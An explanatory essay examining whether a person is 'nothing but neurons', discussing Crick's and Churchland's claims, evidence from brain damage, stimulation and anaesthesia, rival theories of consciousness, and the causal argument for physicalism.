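# Is a Person Nothing but Neurons? Reductive Neuroscience and Personal Identity

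## What is claimed when a person is called nothing but neurons?

Reductive neuroscience is the attempt to explain mental life by the parts of the nervous system and how they interact. The philosophy of personal identity deals with what a person is and what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Both subjects bear on the claim that a human being is "nothing but" nerve cells, or neurons. People who make this claim usually mean that nothing immaterial does a person's thinking. But the claim can also mean several other things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

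The best-known version of this claim comes from Francis Crick (1916–2004), who worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson. According to the National Library of Medicine's *From Molecular Biology to Neurobiology, 1976-2004*, Crick changed fields at about sixty and spent the rest of his career studying the brain, mostly with the neuroscientist Christof Koch. In 1994 he published *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a book for general readers. In its introduction, which the publisher Simon & Schuster reproduces, he wrote that "You", with your joys, sorrows, memories, ambitions, free will and sense of personal identity, are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells" and the molecules associated with them. He added that Lewis Carroll's Alice might have phrased it as "You're nothing but a pack of neurons."

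Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, gave a more personal version of the claim in *Touching a Nerve: The Self as Brain* (2013). Kirkus Reviews quotes its opening lines, where she describes the habit of thinking of her brain as "that" and of herself as "me", then writes, "Lately, I think about my brain in more intimate terms—as me."

### Crick's hypothesis

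Crick contrasted his hypothesis with the belief, which he found in most religions, that each person has a spirit that can outlive the body. He argued that this spirit is an unnecessary assumption. He retold the story of the astronomer Laplace explaining the solar system to Napoleon, who asked where God came in. Laplace replied that he had no need of that hypothesis. Crick wrote that most neuroscientists now think of the soul in the same way. He admitted that they cannot prove the idea false and named one eminent colleague, John Eccles, who did not regard it as a myth.

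Crick also appealed to the history of science. If an experimenter separates the two cells of a sea urchin's egg after its first division, each grows into a complete but smaller urchin. When biologists first saw this, about a century before Crick wrote, some thought an immaterial Life Force must be responsible, because no chemistry they could imagine would make two animals out of the material for one. Biologists now expect a chemical explanation, though a complicated one. This precedent is a good reason to look for neural explanations first, but it does not guarantee that they will account for consciousness.

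Crick used "reduction" to mean explaining a complex system by the behaviour of its parts and their interactions. This can be repeated at lower levels, with neurons explaining the brain, and ions and molecules explaining the neuron. He argued that it stops at the atom because an atom's chemistry depends almost entirely on the electric charge of its nucleus, so a chemist can ignore what the nucleus is made of. Because concepts at both levels change as knowledge grows, he did not think of reduction as translating one fixed vocabulary into another. He thought philosophers who refuted a rigid definition of reductionism had refuted something that scientists do not practise.

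A common reply is that a person is more than the sum of the parts. Crick accepted this in one sense. He wrote that much of what the brain does is "emergent", meaning that the separate parts do not do it, and that a single neuron is "rather dumb". As he used the term, the whole may differ from a simple sum, but someone who knew the parts and how they interact could in principle understand what the whole does. Other people use "emergent" for something that nobody could understand, even in principle, as the combined behaviour of its parts, a use Crick found mystical.

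Crick's example was benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a hydrogen atom attached to each. Apart from its mass, none of its properties is the arithmetical sum of the properties of those twelve atoms. But if chemists know how the atoms interact, they can use quantum mechanics to calculate how benzene reacts and which light it absorbs. Crick remarked that nobody takes mystical satisfaction in saying that benzene is more than the sum of its parts.

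Crick's hypothesis therefore includes the arrangement and interaction of neurons, so the objection that a heap of neurons is not a person does not contradict it. The example is limited, though, because reactivity and the absorption of light are physical behaviour, which one would expect an account of physical parts to explain. It is less obvious that such an account would explain the look of red. Crick hoped that scientists would find its neural correlate, the neural activity that goes with the experience, but he conceded that finding it might or might not suggest why that activity makes a person see red and not blue.

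### Neurons, glia and the parts of the brain

A neuron has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites that receive signals, and usually one longer fibre, the axon, that carries the neuron's own signals onward. Within the cell, a signal is a change of voltage across the membrane. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a chemical usually carries the signal across. According to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, each neuron in the human cortex forms about 7,000 synapses, for a total of some 150 trillion. The brain also contains other cells, most of them glia, which insulate, nourish and otherwise maintain the neurons.

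The cerebrum, or upper brain, is the largest part of the human brain. It has two halves, called hemispheres, and a folded outer layer, called the cortex. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, lies below the cerebrum at the back. The brain stem joins the brain to the spinal cord and keeps the lungs, heart and other organs working.

For years, textbooks listed 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia in the human brain. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, recalls that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name a source for these figures. She and her colleagues broke brain tissue down into a uniform suspension and counted the cells, identifying neurons by a protein in their nuclei. They arrived at 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's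 mass but has only 16 billion neurons, and the rest of the brain, including the brain stem, has roughly one billion.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned the count of 86 billion neurons because it comes from only four male brains. Their average was 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. From these figures he calculated a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 99 billion for the average in men generally. Five female brains, which Roberto Lent's laboratory had counted with the same technique, gave a range of only 61 to 73 billion. The women were older than most of the men and their brains were lighter, but Goriely found no convincing explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure and stressed the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains, but recommended caution in using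 such estimates.

It makes no philosophical difference whether a human brain has 70 billion neurons or 90 billion. Their location matters more, because about four-fifths of Crick's vast assembly is in the cerebellum, which is hardly what people have in mind when they locate themselves in their heads. A brain is also not just a set of neurons, since about half of its cells are of other kinds. Crick allowed for this in a more careful wording, where he added "(and other cells)" to the nerve cells.

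### Five claims in one phrase

The philosopher John Searle complained that Crick never made clear which kind of reductionism he was proposing. Conscious Entities, a website on the philosophy of mind, reports the complaint and finds some justice in it, adding that the weight of Crick's sentence falls on the words "no more than". Those words, or "nothing but", can express at least five claims:

1. Dependence: a person's mental life depends on neurons, so that it changes or stops when they do.
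2. Explanation: the behaviour of neurons and their interactions can explain mental life.
3. State identity: each mental state or process is a neural state or process.
4. The brain view: the person is a brain, a part of one, or a set of neurons.
5. No self: neurons exist and are active, and there is no self or person besides.

The most modest claim is that a person depends on the brain. Churchland told Kirkus Reviews that "everything that we are really does depend on the brain", and her sentence "I am who I am because my brain is what it is" can be read as claiming only that. A believer in souls could agree with both. The philosopher Colin McGinn made this point against her in The New York Review of Books in 2014: even a follower of Descartes, who holds that the mind is separate and nonphysical, accepts that it depends causally on the brain. Churchland had given a good example of such dependence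 in the same exchange, though for a slightly different purpose: wood cannot burn without oxygen, but oxygen alone does not make a fire.

Most of what Crick explicitly asserted is a claim about explanation. "The scientific belief", as he called it, is that interactions among nerve cells, other cells, and the molecules associated with them can explain our minds. Churchland gave a small example of this kind of explanation in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* She wrote that certain rhythms in nervous systems are properties of a whole network, and that they result from the membrane traits of its various neurons and how those neurons interact. She added that a reductionist research strategy, as she understood it, does not cast doubt on higher-level descriptions. A claim about what neurons can explain is partly a prediction, so present ignorance does not refute it. Explaining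 rhythms supports the claim only to the extent that pains and memories resemble rhythms.

Crick assumed something stronger in an aside in the same sentence, where he glossed "our minds" as "the behavior of our brains", as if the two were already known to be the same. Churchland argues for this identity openly. In *What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?*, she writes, "The mind is what the brain does", and compares the words "mind" and "brain" with "water" and "H2O", two expressions for the same stuff. In *Neuroscience Is Relevant for Philosophy*, an interview with Mölder (2015), she said that she and her husband, the philosopher Paul Churchland, were identity theorists in the 1980s. An identity theorist who says that a pain is a neural process accepts that pains exist. Churchland said that critics who took the couple to deny the existence of mental states had misread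 them.

State identity requires more than a perfect correlation. Even if, as Crick hoped, a person sees red if and only if certain neurons behave in a certain way, the seeing and the firing might still be two things that always occur together. Crick and Koch suggested that synchronised firing at around 40 cycles a second might be the correlate of visual awareness. Conscious Entities observes that, on Crick's general outlook, the firing ought to *be* the awareness.

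The claim that mental processes are brain processes does not imply that understanding the brain is sufficient for understanding the mind, though McGinn also argued that it does. If the identity holds, the right brain process is enough for the mental one to occur. But someone could understand the brain process without understanding it as a mental one, because people can know a thing well under one name and fail to recognise it under another. Churchland's own example, in the interview with Mölder, was the Morning Star and the Evening Star, which are the same object although the two concepts differ.

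None of this establishes what a person is. A woman's digestion is a process in her stomach and intestines, but that does not make her a stomach and intestines. Her thinking might likewise be a process in her brain while she is something larger, such as a whole animal. Getting from state identity to the brain view requires a further premise, perhaps that a person is whatever their thinking occurs in.

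Churchland's "as me" sentence comes closest to the brain view, and the subtitle of her book suggests it too. But when *New Scientist* asked her whether we are our brains, in an interview excerpted in Cook's *Patricia Churchland on Brains R Us*, she answered that adequate explanations were still lacking, though the evidence pointed that way. The evidence she usually cites concerns drugs, injuries and surgery, and it bears directly on mental states but bears on what the person is only if the further premise is added.

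The Brooklyn Rail's *Me, Myself, And My Mind* (2013), a review of the book, shows how easily the claims are confused. The reviewer restates Churchland's position as two equations, "I equal my brain" and "brain equals me", and finds the first tame and the second momentous. If the equals sign means identity, the order cannot matter. A reader who sees a difference is probably taking the first equation to mean that a person depends on their brain.

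The claim that there is no self at all has a long history. An essay published by Ars Electronica traces the modern form of the question to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who looked inward for a self and found only particular perceptions. Crick put "You" in quotation marks, and Conscious Entities takes this as a sign that he was tempted by scepticism about the self. He also put "itself" in quotation marks in a passage on free will, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Francis Crick*, which says that a machine that makes plans will seem to itself to have free will if it has an image of "itself". These are only hints, and other lines in the book suggest otherwise. Crick invited readers to believe that "I am the detailed behavior of a set of nerve cells", which says what the self is without denying that it exists. He did mock the narrower idea of an inner onlooker,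 through an imaginary husband who assures Mabel that he is "in there somewhere". Prospect reports that Churchland "certainly believes in the self".

The brain view and the denial of the self cannot both be true. Brains exist, so if each person is a brain, persons exist too. Someone who says "nothing but neurons" to debunk the self, and then adds that we are our brains, has switched from denying the self to the brain view.

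### A process or a thing

Crick's two most quoted phrases also differ in that one refers to a process and the other to a thing, or a collection of things. The *behaviour* of an assembly of cells goes on for a time, like a storm or a conversation. A *pack* of neurons can exist whether or not anything is happening in it. Churchland also switches between the two within two sentences when she writes that there is only one thing, the brain, and then that the mind is what the brain does.

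Neurons can outlast the behaviour that Crick had in mind. Just after death they are still in place, and a preserved brain may sit in a jar for decades, but the behaviour has stopped. If a person is that behaviour, the person no longer exists, but if a person is the pack of neurons, the person in the jar still exists, though dead.

Sleep raises this difficulty too. Consciousness "vanishes in coma and in deep sleep", Churchland said to Mölder, but the brain remains. Neurons stay active during sleep, though the pattern of their activity changes. Whether a person continues to exist through sleep therefore depends on which neural behaviour the person is identified with. If any neural activity counts, the process continues all night. If only the activity that goes with consciousness counts, the process stops and starts again, and someone who identifies persons with it has to say either that they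 cease to exist at night or that a person can have gaps. A process can have gaps, since a cricket match that stops at the close of play is still the same match when it resumes the next morning. But when Churchland says of consciousness in Prospect, "I lose it at night when I go to sleep", the "I" who loses it and gets it back must exist in between.

Churchland has proposed a third candidate. In the abstract of *Self-Representation in Nervous Systems* (2002), she identifies the self with "a set of representational capacities of the physical brain", by which she means the brain's abilities to model its own body and inner states and to tell them from the world outside. A capacity is neither an organ nor an activity. A sleeping pianist keeps her ability to play, and a self made of capacities could similarly last through a dreamless night. It could also end while the brain lived on, if an injury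 destroyed only those capacities. On this account the self depends on the brain and belongs to it without being the brain, so the account fits the brain view badly, even though Churchland later subtitled her book "The Self as Brain".

### One and the same, or exactly alike

The word "same" has two senses, and the question of whether a person lasts through the night, or through fifty years, uses the sense that philosophers call numerical identity. Two new umbrellas of the same make may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two umbrellas. After a year of use, one of them has faded and has a bent rib. It is no longer exactly like the umbrella its owner bought, but it is numerically identical with it because it is still that very umbrella.

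Claims about neurons use both senses of identity. Churchland means numerical identity when she says that mental states are brain states, just as the Morning Star is the Evening Star. Crick means qualitative identity when he supposes that the neural correlate of red might be "exactly the same" in two people's brains and infers that both would then see red in the same way. Their brain states would match, but each person would have their own experience.

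Questions about survival concern numerical identity. A woman of seventy may want to know whether she is the same person as a particular girl of seven, even though the two differ in nearly every respect. Crick's list of what neurons account for includes a person's *sense* of personal identity, which is a mental state like the others on the list. Explaining that sense would show why the woman feels that she was the girl. It would not by itself settle whether she was, because two people whose brains were exactly alike this morning would both have woken with the same sense of having lived yesterday's life, and they would still be two people.

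## How far does mental life depend on neurons?

A blow to the head can knock someone out, so consciousness clearly depends on the brain in some way. Crick's list of joys, memories and ambitions implies a much finer dependence, in which a change to one part of the brain alters one part of mental life and leaves the rest alone. Researchers have looked for this finer dependence in patients with brain damage, patients whose brains surgeons stimulate electrically, and people under anaesthesia.

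### Damage, stimulation and anaesthesia

The best-known patient with a specific loss is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could not form lasting memories of new events, though he scored slightly higher on an intelligence test than before the operation. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days but never remembered having tried it before.

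The tissue that Scoville removed was therefore necessary for one kind of memory, but not for reasoning or for learning a manual skill. A case like this can show that an ability needs certain tissue, at least in that patient's brain, but not that the ability is located there. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (Masi, 2023) gives the example of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Someone whose thalamus stopped working would see nothing, but nobody would conclude that visual experience occurs in the thalamus.

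Brain damage can also separate an ability from the experience that normally comes with it. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes blindsight, in which people with a damaged visual cortex appear to respond to things in front of them while insisting they see nothing.

Most of the brain's neurons seem to make little difference to whether a person is conscious. The cerebellum holds most of them, yet according to Masi, damage to it upsets balance and movement without affecting a person's state of consciousness. Masi also notes that a few people have lived without a cerebellum at all, some with only mild or moderate difficulties.

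Electrical stimulation adds activity instead of removing tissue. Scientific American traces the method to the American physician Robert Bartholow, who in 1874 stimulated the brain of a conscious patient and probably hastened her death. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, Wilder Penfield of the Montreal Neurological Institute used a refined version to map the areas of the cortex involved in movement and sensation. Patients can be awake during the procedure because brain tissue has no pain receptors.

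In 2009 a French team led by Michel Desmurget and Angela Sirigu described seven patients whose brains surgeons had stimulated during awake surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong wish to move a limb or to speak. When the current was stronger, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs and mouths move, but they firmly denied having moved.

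Activity that an electrode triggers can be enough, in an otherwise working brain, to produce an intention that the patient had no other reason to form. This is evidence of cause and effect, which a brain scan alone cannot supply because, as Nautilus' *The search for where consciousness lives in the brain* explains, scanners record activity without altering it. Stimulation is a poorer guide to location, because neurons pass signals on and the experience may depend on activity that the current has triggered elsewhere.

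Anaesthesia reversibly removes experience in general. Mass General's *Cortical Network Engagement Differs During Different States of Un/consciousness in Humans* reports the responses to brief electrical pulses applied to people's brains while they were awake, in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. In both unconscious states the responses were fewer, smaller and more variable than in waking, and the activity was less complex and less connected. The changes were much the same across the brain in sleep, but under anaesthesia they were greatest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

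An anaesthetic may not need to reach the whole brain to cause unconsciousness. Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-of-consciousness*, report that minute quantities of certain anaesthetics in one small area of the brain stem can make rodents unconscious. Rodents with damage to that area are relatively insensitive to the same drugs given in the ordinary way.

Masi points out that a patient who does not respond, and later remembers nothing, may still have been conscious. Patients under "twilight" anaesthesia follow instructions during an operation but cannot recall doing so afterwards. Strictly, then, anaesthesia shows only that responsiveness and later memory depend on neural activity. The collapse of complex neural activity under deep anaesthesia supports the reasonable inference that experience stops too, but nobody can directly observe the absence of experience.

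### When relatives say that someone has changed

Brain damage can change someone so much that others hesitate to call them the same person. After an iron rod went through the front of Phineas Gage's brain in 1848, his friends said he was "no longer Gage". In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked which mental changes make people say this.

They surveyed 248 volunteers from online support groups, about three-quarters of whom described a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or unfeeling. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, whose best-known symptom is memory loss. The other 58, who served as a comparison group, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

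The relatives rated each patient's symptoms and said how much the patient had changed on a list of traits. Strohminger and Nichols made one measure from the fifteen traits most connected with morality, such as honesty and compassion, and another from the fifteen least connected with it, such as curiosity and humour. One of four questions about identity asked how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average answer was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. All three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same degree, so their overall severity does not explain the difference.

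A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of change contributed when the others were held constant. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, so a difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The coefficient for loss of language was 0.15. Depression, memory loss and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

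The finding about memory is less secure than the one about morality. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of 114. Each patient's moral and identity ratings also came from the same relative, so a wife hurt by her husband's coldness may rate him lower on both.

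The relatives' answers also concern what the patients were like, which the previous section called qualitative identity, and not whether they still existed. The answers came in degrees, and the questions about traits asked how much *the patient* had changed since the illness began, which assumes that the same person was there before and after. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone who says "I lost my grandmother a long time ago", referring to her character, and "I visited my grandmother today", referring to the person herself, without any sense of contradiction.

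*One—But Not the Same* reports that several critics, including the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, have made this objection to such studies. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that people do regard moral goodness as the quality that defines a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." Even if most people believe this, a survey of their beliefs cannot establish that a man with frontotemporal dementia has ceased to exist, though it does help explain why his family may grieve for him while he is alive.

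### Crick and Koch's search for a neural correlate

In 1990 Crick and Koch suggested a way to find out which neural activity experience depends on. At the time most neuroscientists avoided studying consciousness, partly because philosophers could not agree on what it was. According to the National Library of Medicine, Crick and Koch argued that scientists could study it without defining it first. They proposed looking for its neural correlates, narrowed down to the smallest set of neurons that goes with a particular perception. Crick concentrated on vision in mammals, where experiments had already produced plenty of data.

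A correlate might also help to solve a puzzle about vision. The brain processes an object's shape, colour and movement separately, yet a person sees a single red ball rolling across the floor. Experiments suggested that when the visual cortex responds to something, certain groups of neurons fire in step, about 40 times a second. Crick and Koch proposed that this synchrony might mark out whatever a person is attending to. Horgan (2024), in *Francis Crick's Depressing Hypothesis*, compares the brain's neurons to a chattering crowd in which the synchronised ones sing the same song. In this comparison, when someone looks at the drawing that can be either a vase or two faces, one group sings "vase" and another sings "profiles", although the picture has not changed.

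In 1991 Crick told Horgan that the idea was "a good, brave, first attempt" but that he doubted it would turn out to be right. The best evidence for the oscillations came from anaesthetised cats, which is awkward for a proposed correlate of consciousness. In 2003 Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient for consciousness. They also suggested the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, as a place where the brain might combine perceptions, but Masi reports that it now looks more like a router of information.

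These failures count more against particular candidates than against the search, because Crick and Koch's proposal was specific enough for evidence to count against it. After Crick died, Koch took up integrated information theory, which in 2025 underwent one of the most demanding tests any theory of consciousness has faced.

### Two theories tested against each other

According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself in a way that its separate parts could not. Supporters think that in humans this network lies mainly at the back of the cortex. In the rival global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Supporters of this theory call the amplification "ignition" and think the prefrontal cortex is central to it.

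*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results of the test. The team, the Cogitate Consortium, included leading supporters of both theories. They agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

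The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown on a screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which shows where brain activity changes but not exactly when. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which times activity precisely by measuring magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

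The consortium first tested where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer could distinguish patients' viewing of faces from their viewing of objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the cortex, but only about 70% using prefrontal electrodes. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back, but hardly at all from prefrontal activity, even though participants saw the direction. Adding the prefrontal data to the rest did not improve accuracy. These results fit the predictions of integrated information theory. They also fit workspace theory's predictions about the type of picture, but fit poorly with its predictions about the picture's details.

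The theories also differed on how the brain sustains an experience. Under integrated information theory, activity at the back of the cortex should continue for as long as the picture is visible. The researchers found such activity at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to pass, though information about the direction of a face did not last. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but none showed the predicted pair in the main analysis. Electrodes elsewhere in the brain recorded responses to the picture's disappearance, so the method could detect them.

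Finally, the consortium looked for synchrony between regions. Integrated information theorists had predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, but the synchrony observed there was brief and at the wrong frequencies. The consortium considered this the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, but noted that few electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas. Using the agreed measure, it also did not find the link with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory had predicted, though it did find one using a different measure that it tried afterwards.

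Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction survived intact. Both theories remain viable, because the experiment tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain, which supporters can revise while keeping their central ideas. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment compared different experiences rather than experience with its absence. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

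### The cortex or the brain stem

Supporters of both theories look for consciousness in the cortex. In August 2026 the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron argued in *The Neuroscientist* that its most basic form arises in the brain stem. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, explains that they distinguish this "raw sentience", the bare feeling of being present, from the particular things a person is aware of, such as sights and sounds. They accept that the cortex supplies much of what people are aware of.

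Devor and Baron's main argument is about pain. Stimulating the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds, but they say that it almost never hurts. In *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007), Devor had already argued that epileptic discharges spreading through the cortex do not produce pain and that damage to the cortex does not eliminate it. Dolan cites a patient in a 2015 case study who could still feel pain fully, despite extensive damage to the areas that most researchers believe process it. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that pain differs from vision because vision requires elaborate computation, which the cortex provides, while the message of pain, to fight or flee, is available as soon as the signal reaches the nervous system's first relay.

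If the cortex produced pain in the way it seems to produce flashes of light, stimulating it with an electrode should cause pain more often than it does. But failing to cause an experience is weaker evidence than causing one, because pain might need a pattern of activity across several areas of cortex at once, which a single electrode cannot reproduce. And if pain is an exception among the senses, it is a risky basis for conclusions about consciousness in general.

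Brain-stem injuries are also hard to interpret because more than one view can explain their effects. Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness* notes that even a small injury to parts of the brain stem can cause a profound and lasting loss of consciousness. According to *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper found that patients remained conscious after surgeons had removed large areas of cortex, or even a whole hemisphere. Devor and Baron's view would explain this difference, but so would the more common view, described in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, that the upper brain stem enables consciousness without being where it occurs, much as a power supply enables a radio to play. Patients who lose part of the cortex also keep the rest, which may be enough to sustain consciousness.

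The anaesthetic experiments on rodents have the same weakness. A drug in the brain stem can switch consciousness off, but Masi describes an experiment in which stimulating part of the thalamus woke macaques from stable anaesthesia. If controlling consciousness were enough to show where it is located, the macaque experiment would support the thalamus as strongly as the rodent experiments support the brain stem.

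Children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex, offer a more direct test. In 2004 the Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with five families with such children. Scientific American reports that the children giggled, played with toys and responded emotionally to what was going on, and that Merker could not believe they felt nothing. The philosopher Matthias Michel doubts that such behaviour requires experience, because people with blindsight also respond to things they say they do not see. The comparison does not settle whether the children feel anything, because they cannot speak, whereas blindsight patients can say what they do and do not experience.

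Michel has said he might change his mind if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it when researchers stimulated the structures below. "I would be blown away," he told Scientific American. Focused ultrasound can now reach deep structures in the brain without surgery. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who leans towards the cortex, thinks there is not yet enough evidence to support either side fully.

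### Agreement on dependence, but not on mechanism

Researchers disagree about what the brain stem could do alone, but virtually all neuroscientists agree, according to Scientific American, that consciousness in a healthy human brain depends on constant exchange between the cortex and the structures beneath it. Mental life also depends on neurons in as much detail as Crick's hypothesis requires, at least for the abilities researchers have studied most closely. For example, whether a man can remember this morning and whether a patient feels that she has moved her hand both depend on neurons.

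More than thirty years after Crick's book, neuroscientists can often say which part of the brain a mental ability needs, but they don't agree on how or why neural activity gives rise to experience, or which activity does so. In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, the philosopher Tim Bayne recalls that he and Seth listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain in 2022, and that a broader survey in 2024 counted more than 200. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, still call understanding the biophysical basis of consciousness "a substantial challenge".

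## Does dependence show that the mind is only neural activity?

Even if neuroscientists could identify the neural activity that goes with each experience, philosophers who disagree about what an experience is could all accept those correlations.

A drug that acts on the brain may stop a man's toothache, and people with four different views of the mind would all expect it to work. An identity theorist thinks the toothache was a pattern of neural activity, so ending the activity ended the pain. A functionalist thinks pain is whatever inner state does a certain job, such as registering damage and making people seek relief, and that the drug stopped the neurons that do this job in humans. A property dualist thinks the man is a physical thing with some non-physical properties, including the way his toothache feels, and that a law of nature ties these properties to his neural activity. Someone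 who believes in souls can say that the man's soul feels pain only when a working brain sends it the right signals.

Masi, a critic of identity theory, quotes the psychologist and philosopher William James, who accepted that thought is a function of the brain. James pointed out that this could mean either that the brain produces thought or that it only transmits it, as a prism spreads white light into colours. Breaking the prism removes the colours, even though the prism is not the source of the light.

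James was right that dependence alone does not rule this out. But physicists can detect light before it reaches a prism, and nobody has detected a thought before it reaches a brain. It is also hard to say what Molaison's soul contributed to remembering if it could not keep a new memory without his hippocampus. A believer can reply that soul and brain remember together, but must then explain what the soul does.

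Eccles, the colleague whom Crick named as an exception, tried to give one. He had shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on how nerve cells signal. In *How the Self Controls Its Brain*, published the same year as Crick's book, he divided the cortex into about 40 million tiny cylinders called dendrons and linked each to a "psychon", a non-physical unit of conscious experience. In his model, when someone decides to act, psychons briefly raise the probability that selected neurons will fire, through a quantum effect on the release of chemicals at their synapses. In perception, the neurons act on the psychons. Eccles developed the model with the nuclear physicist Friedrich Beck, and argued that it allowed the mind to act on the brain without violating the conservation of energy.

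### The causal argument

Physicalists, who hold that mental states are physical, have an argument that does separate these views. According to Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, philosophers widely regard it as the most compelling argument for physicalism. Applied to the mind, it runs as follows:

1. Closure: every physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
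2. Mental causation: mental events have physical effects.
3. No double causation: mental events do not routinely cause those effects a second time over, alongside separate physical causes.
4. Therefore, mental events are physical events.

Suppose the man's toothache makes him reach for the telephone. By closure, the movement of his arm also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably activity in his brain at the time of the pain. If the pain were something separate, the movement would have two causes, each enough to produce it. Barbara Montero's *Varieties of Causal Closure* compares a non-physical mind to a ghost flipping switches in a machine whose other parts already flip every switch. The more reasonable conclusion is that the pain is the brain activity, or part of it.

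The argument depends mainly on the premise of closure, which scientists have not always believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) traces its history. In the early seventeenth century, natural philosophers thought that only the impact of one particle on another could move matter. Leibniz saw that this left no room for Descartes' immaterial mind to move the body. Newton's physics allowed many kinds of force, and his early followers included mental ones. Once physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, mental forces could still exist, but they had to obey strict laws. Most scientists gave up on such forces only in the twentieth century, after physiologists had studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that ordinary physical forces could not explain.

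This history helps to answer a charge of circularity. The philosopher Justin Tiehen objects that physicalists already believe that every event is physical, and closure follows trivially from that. If they had no other reason to accept closure, they could not use it to support physicalism. Ney replies that advances in physics, chemistry and neuroscience give them another reason.

The support for causal closure is good but indirect. Physiologists have found no special mental force in the cells they have examined, but they have not traced all the physical causes of a human decision. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* raises two further doubts. A non-physical cause would not have to break any conservation law, and on one view of physics there are no causes at the fundamental level. Physicalists can answer the second doubt by restating closure without the word "cause", as the claim that earlier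 physical events and physical laws fix the chances of every later physical event.

### Which premise each opponent rejects

Eccles had to reject closure. His appeal to the conservation of energy does not help him, because a psychon that raised a neuron's chance of firing would change the chance that earlier physical events had fixed. His co-author, the philosopher Karl Popper, rejected closure openly, writing in *Materialism Criticized* that the physical world must be open to outside influence if we are to explain human freedom rather than explain it away.

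Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, defends this option as worth exploring but does not adopt it. He notes that no experiment has ruled out mental influences on matter. In the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a physical system changes in a special way when someone measures it. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and it might be an observation by a conscious mind. Chalmers admits that there is little direct evidence for gaps in the physical causes of behaviour. He also sees a difficulty that applies to Eccles's psychons. A mind would have to act non-randomly to make an interesting difference to what people do, and this would violate the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts.

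Other dualists keep closure and deny mental causation. Their view, epiphenomenalism, is that brain activity causes experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim accepted this for the felt qualities of experience, though not for the rest of the mind. One strange consequence is that when the man with toothache says "my tooth hurts", the hurting plays no part in making him say so. Papineau points out in *The Problem of Consciousness* that consciousness would not even influence the opinions of epiphenomenalists.

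A few philosophers accept double causation instead. They have to suppose that it happens whenever anyone acts on a feeling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on naturalism notes that there is no other example of such an arrangement in nature.

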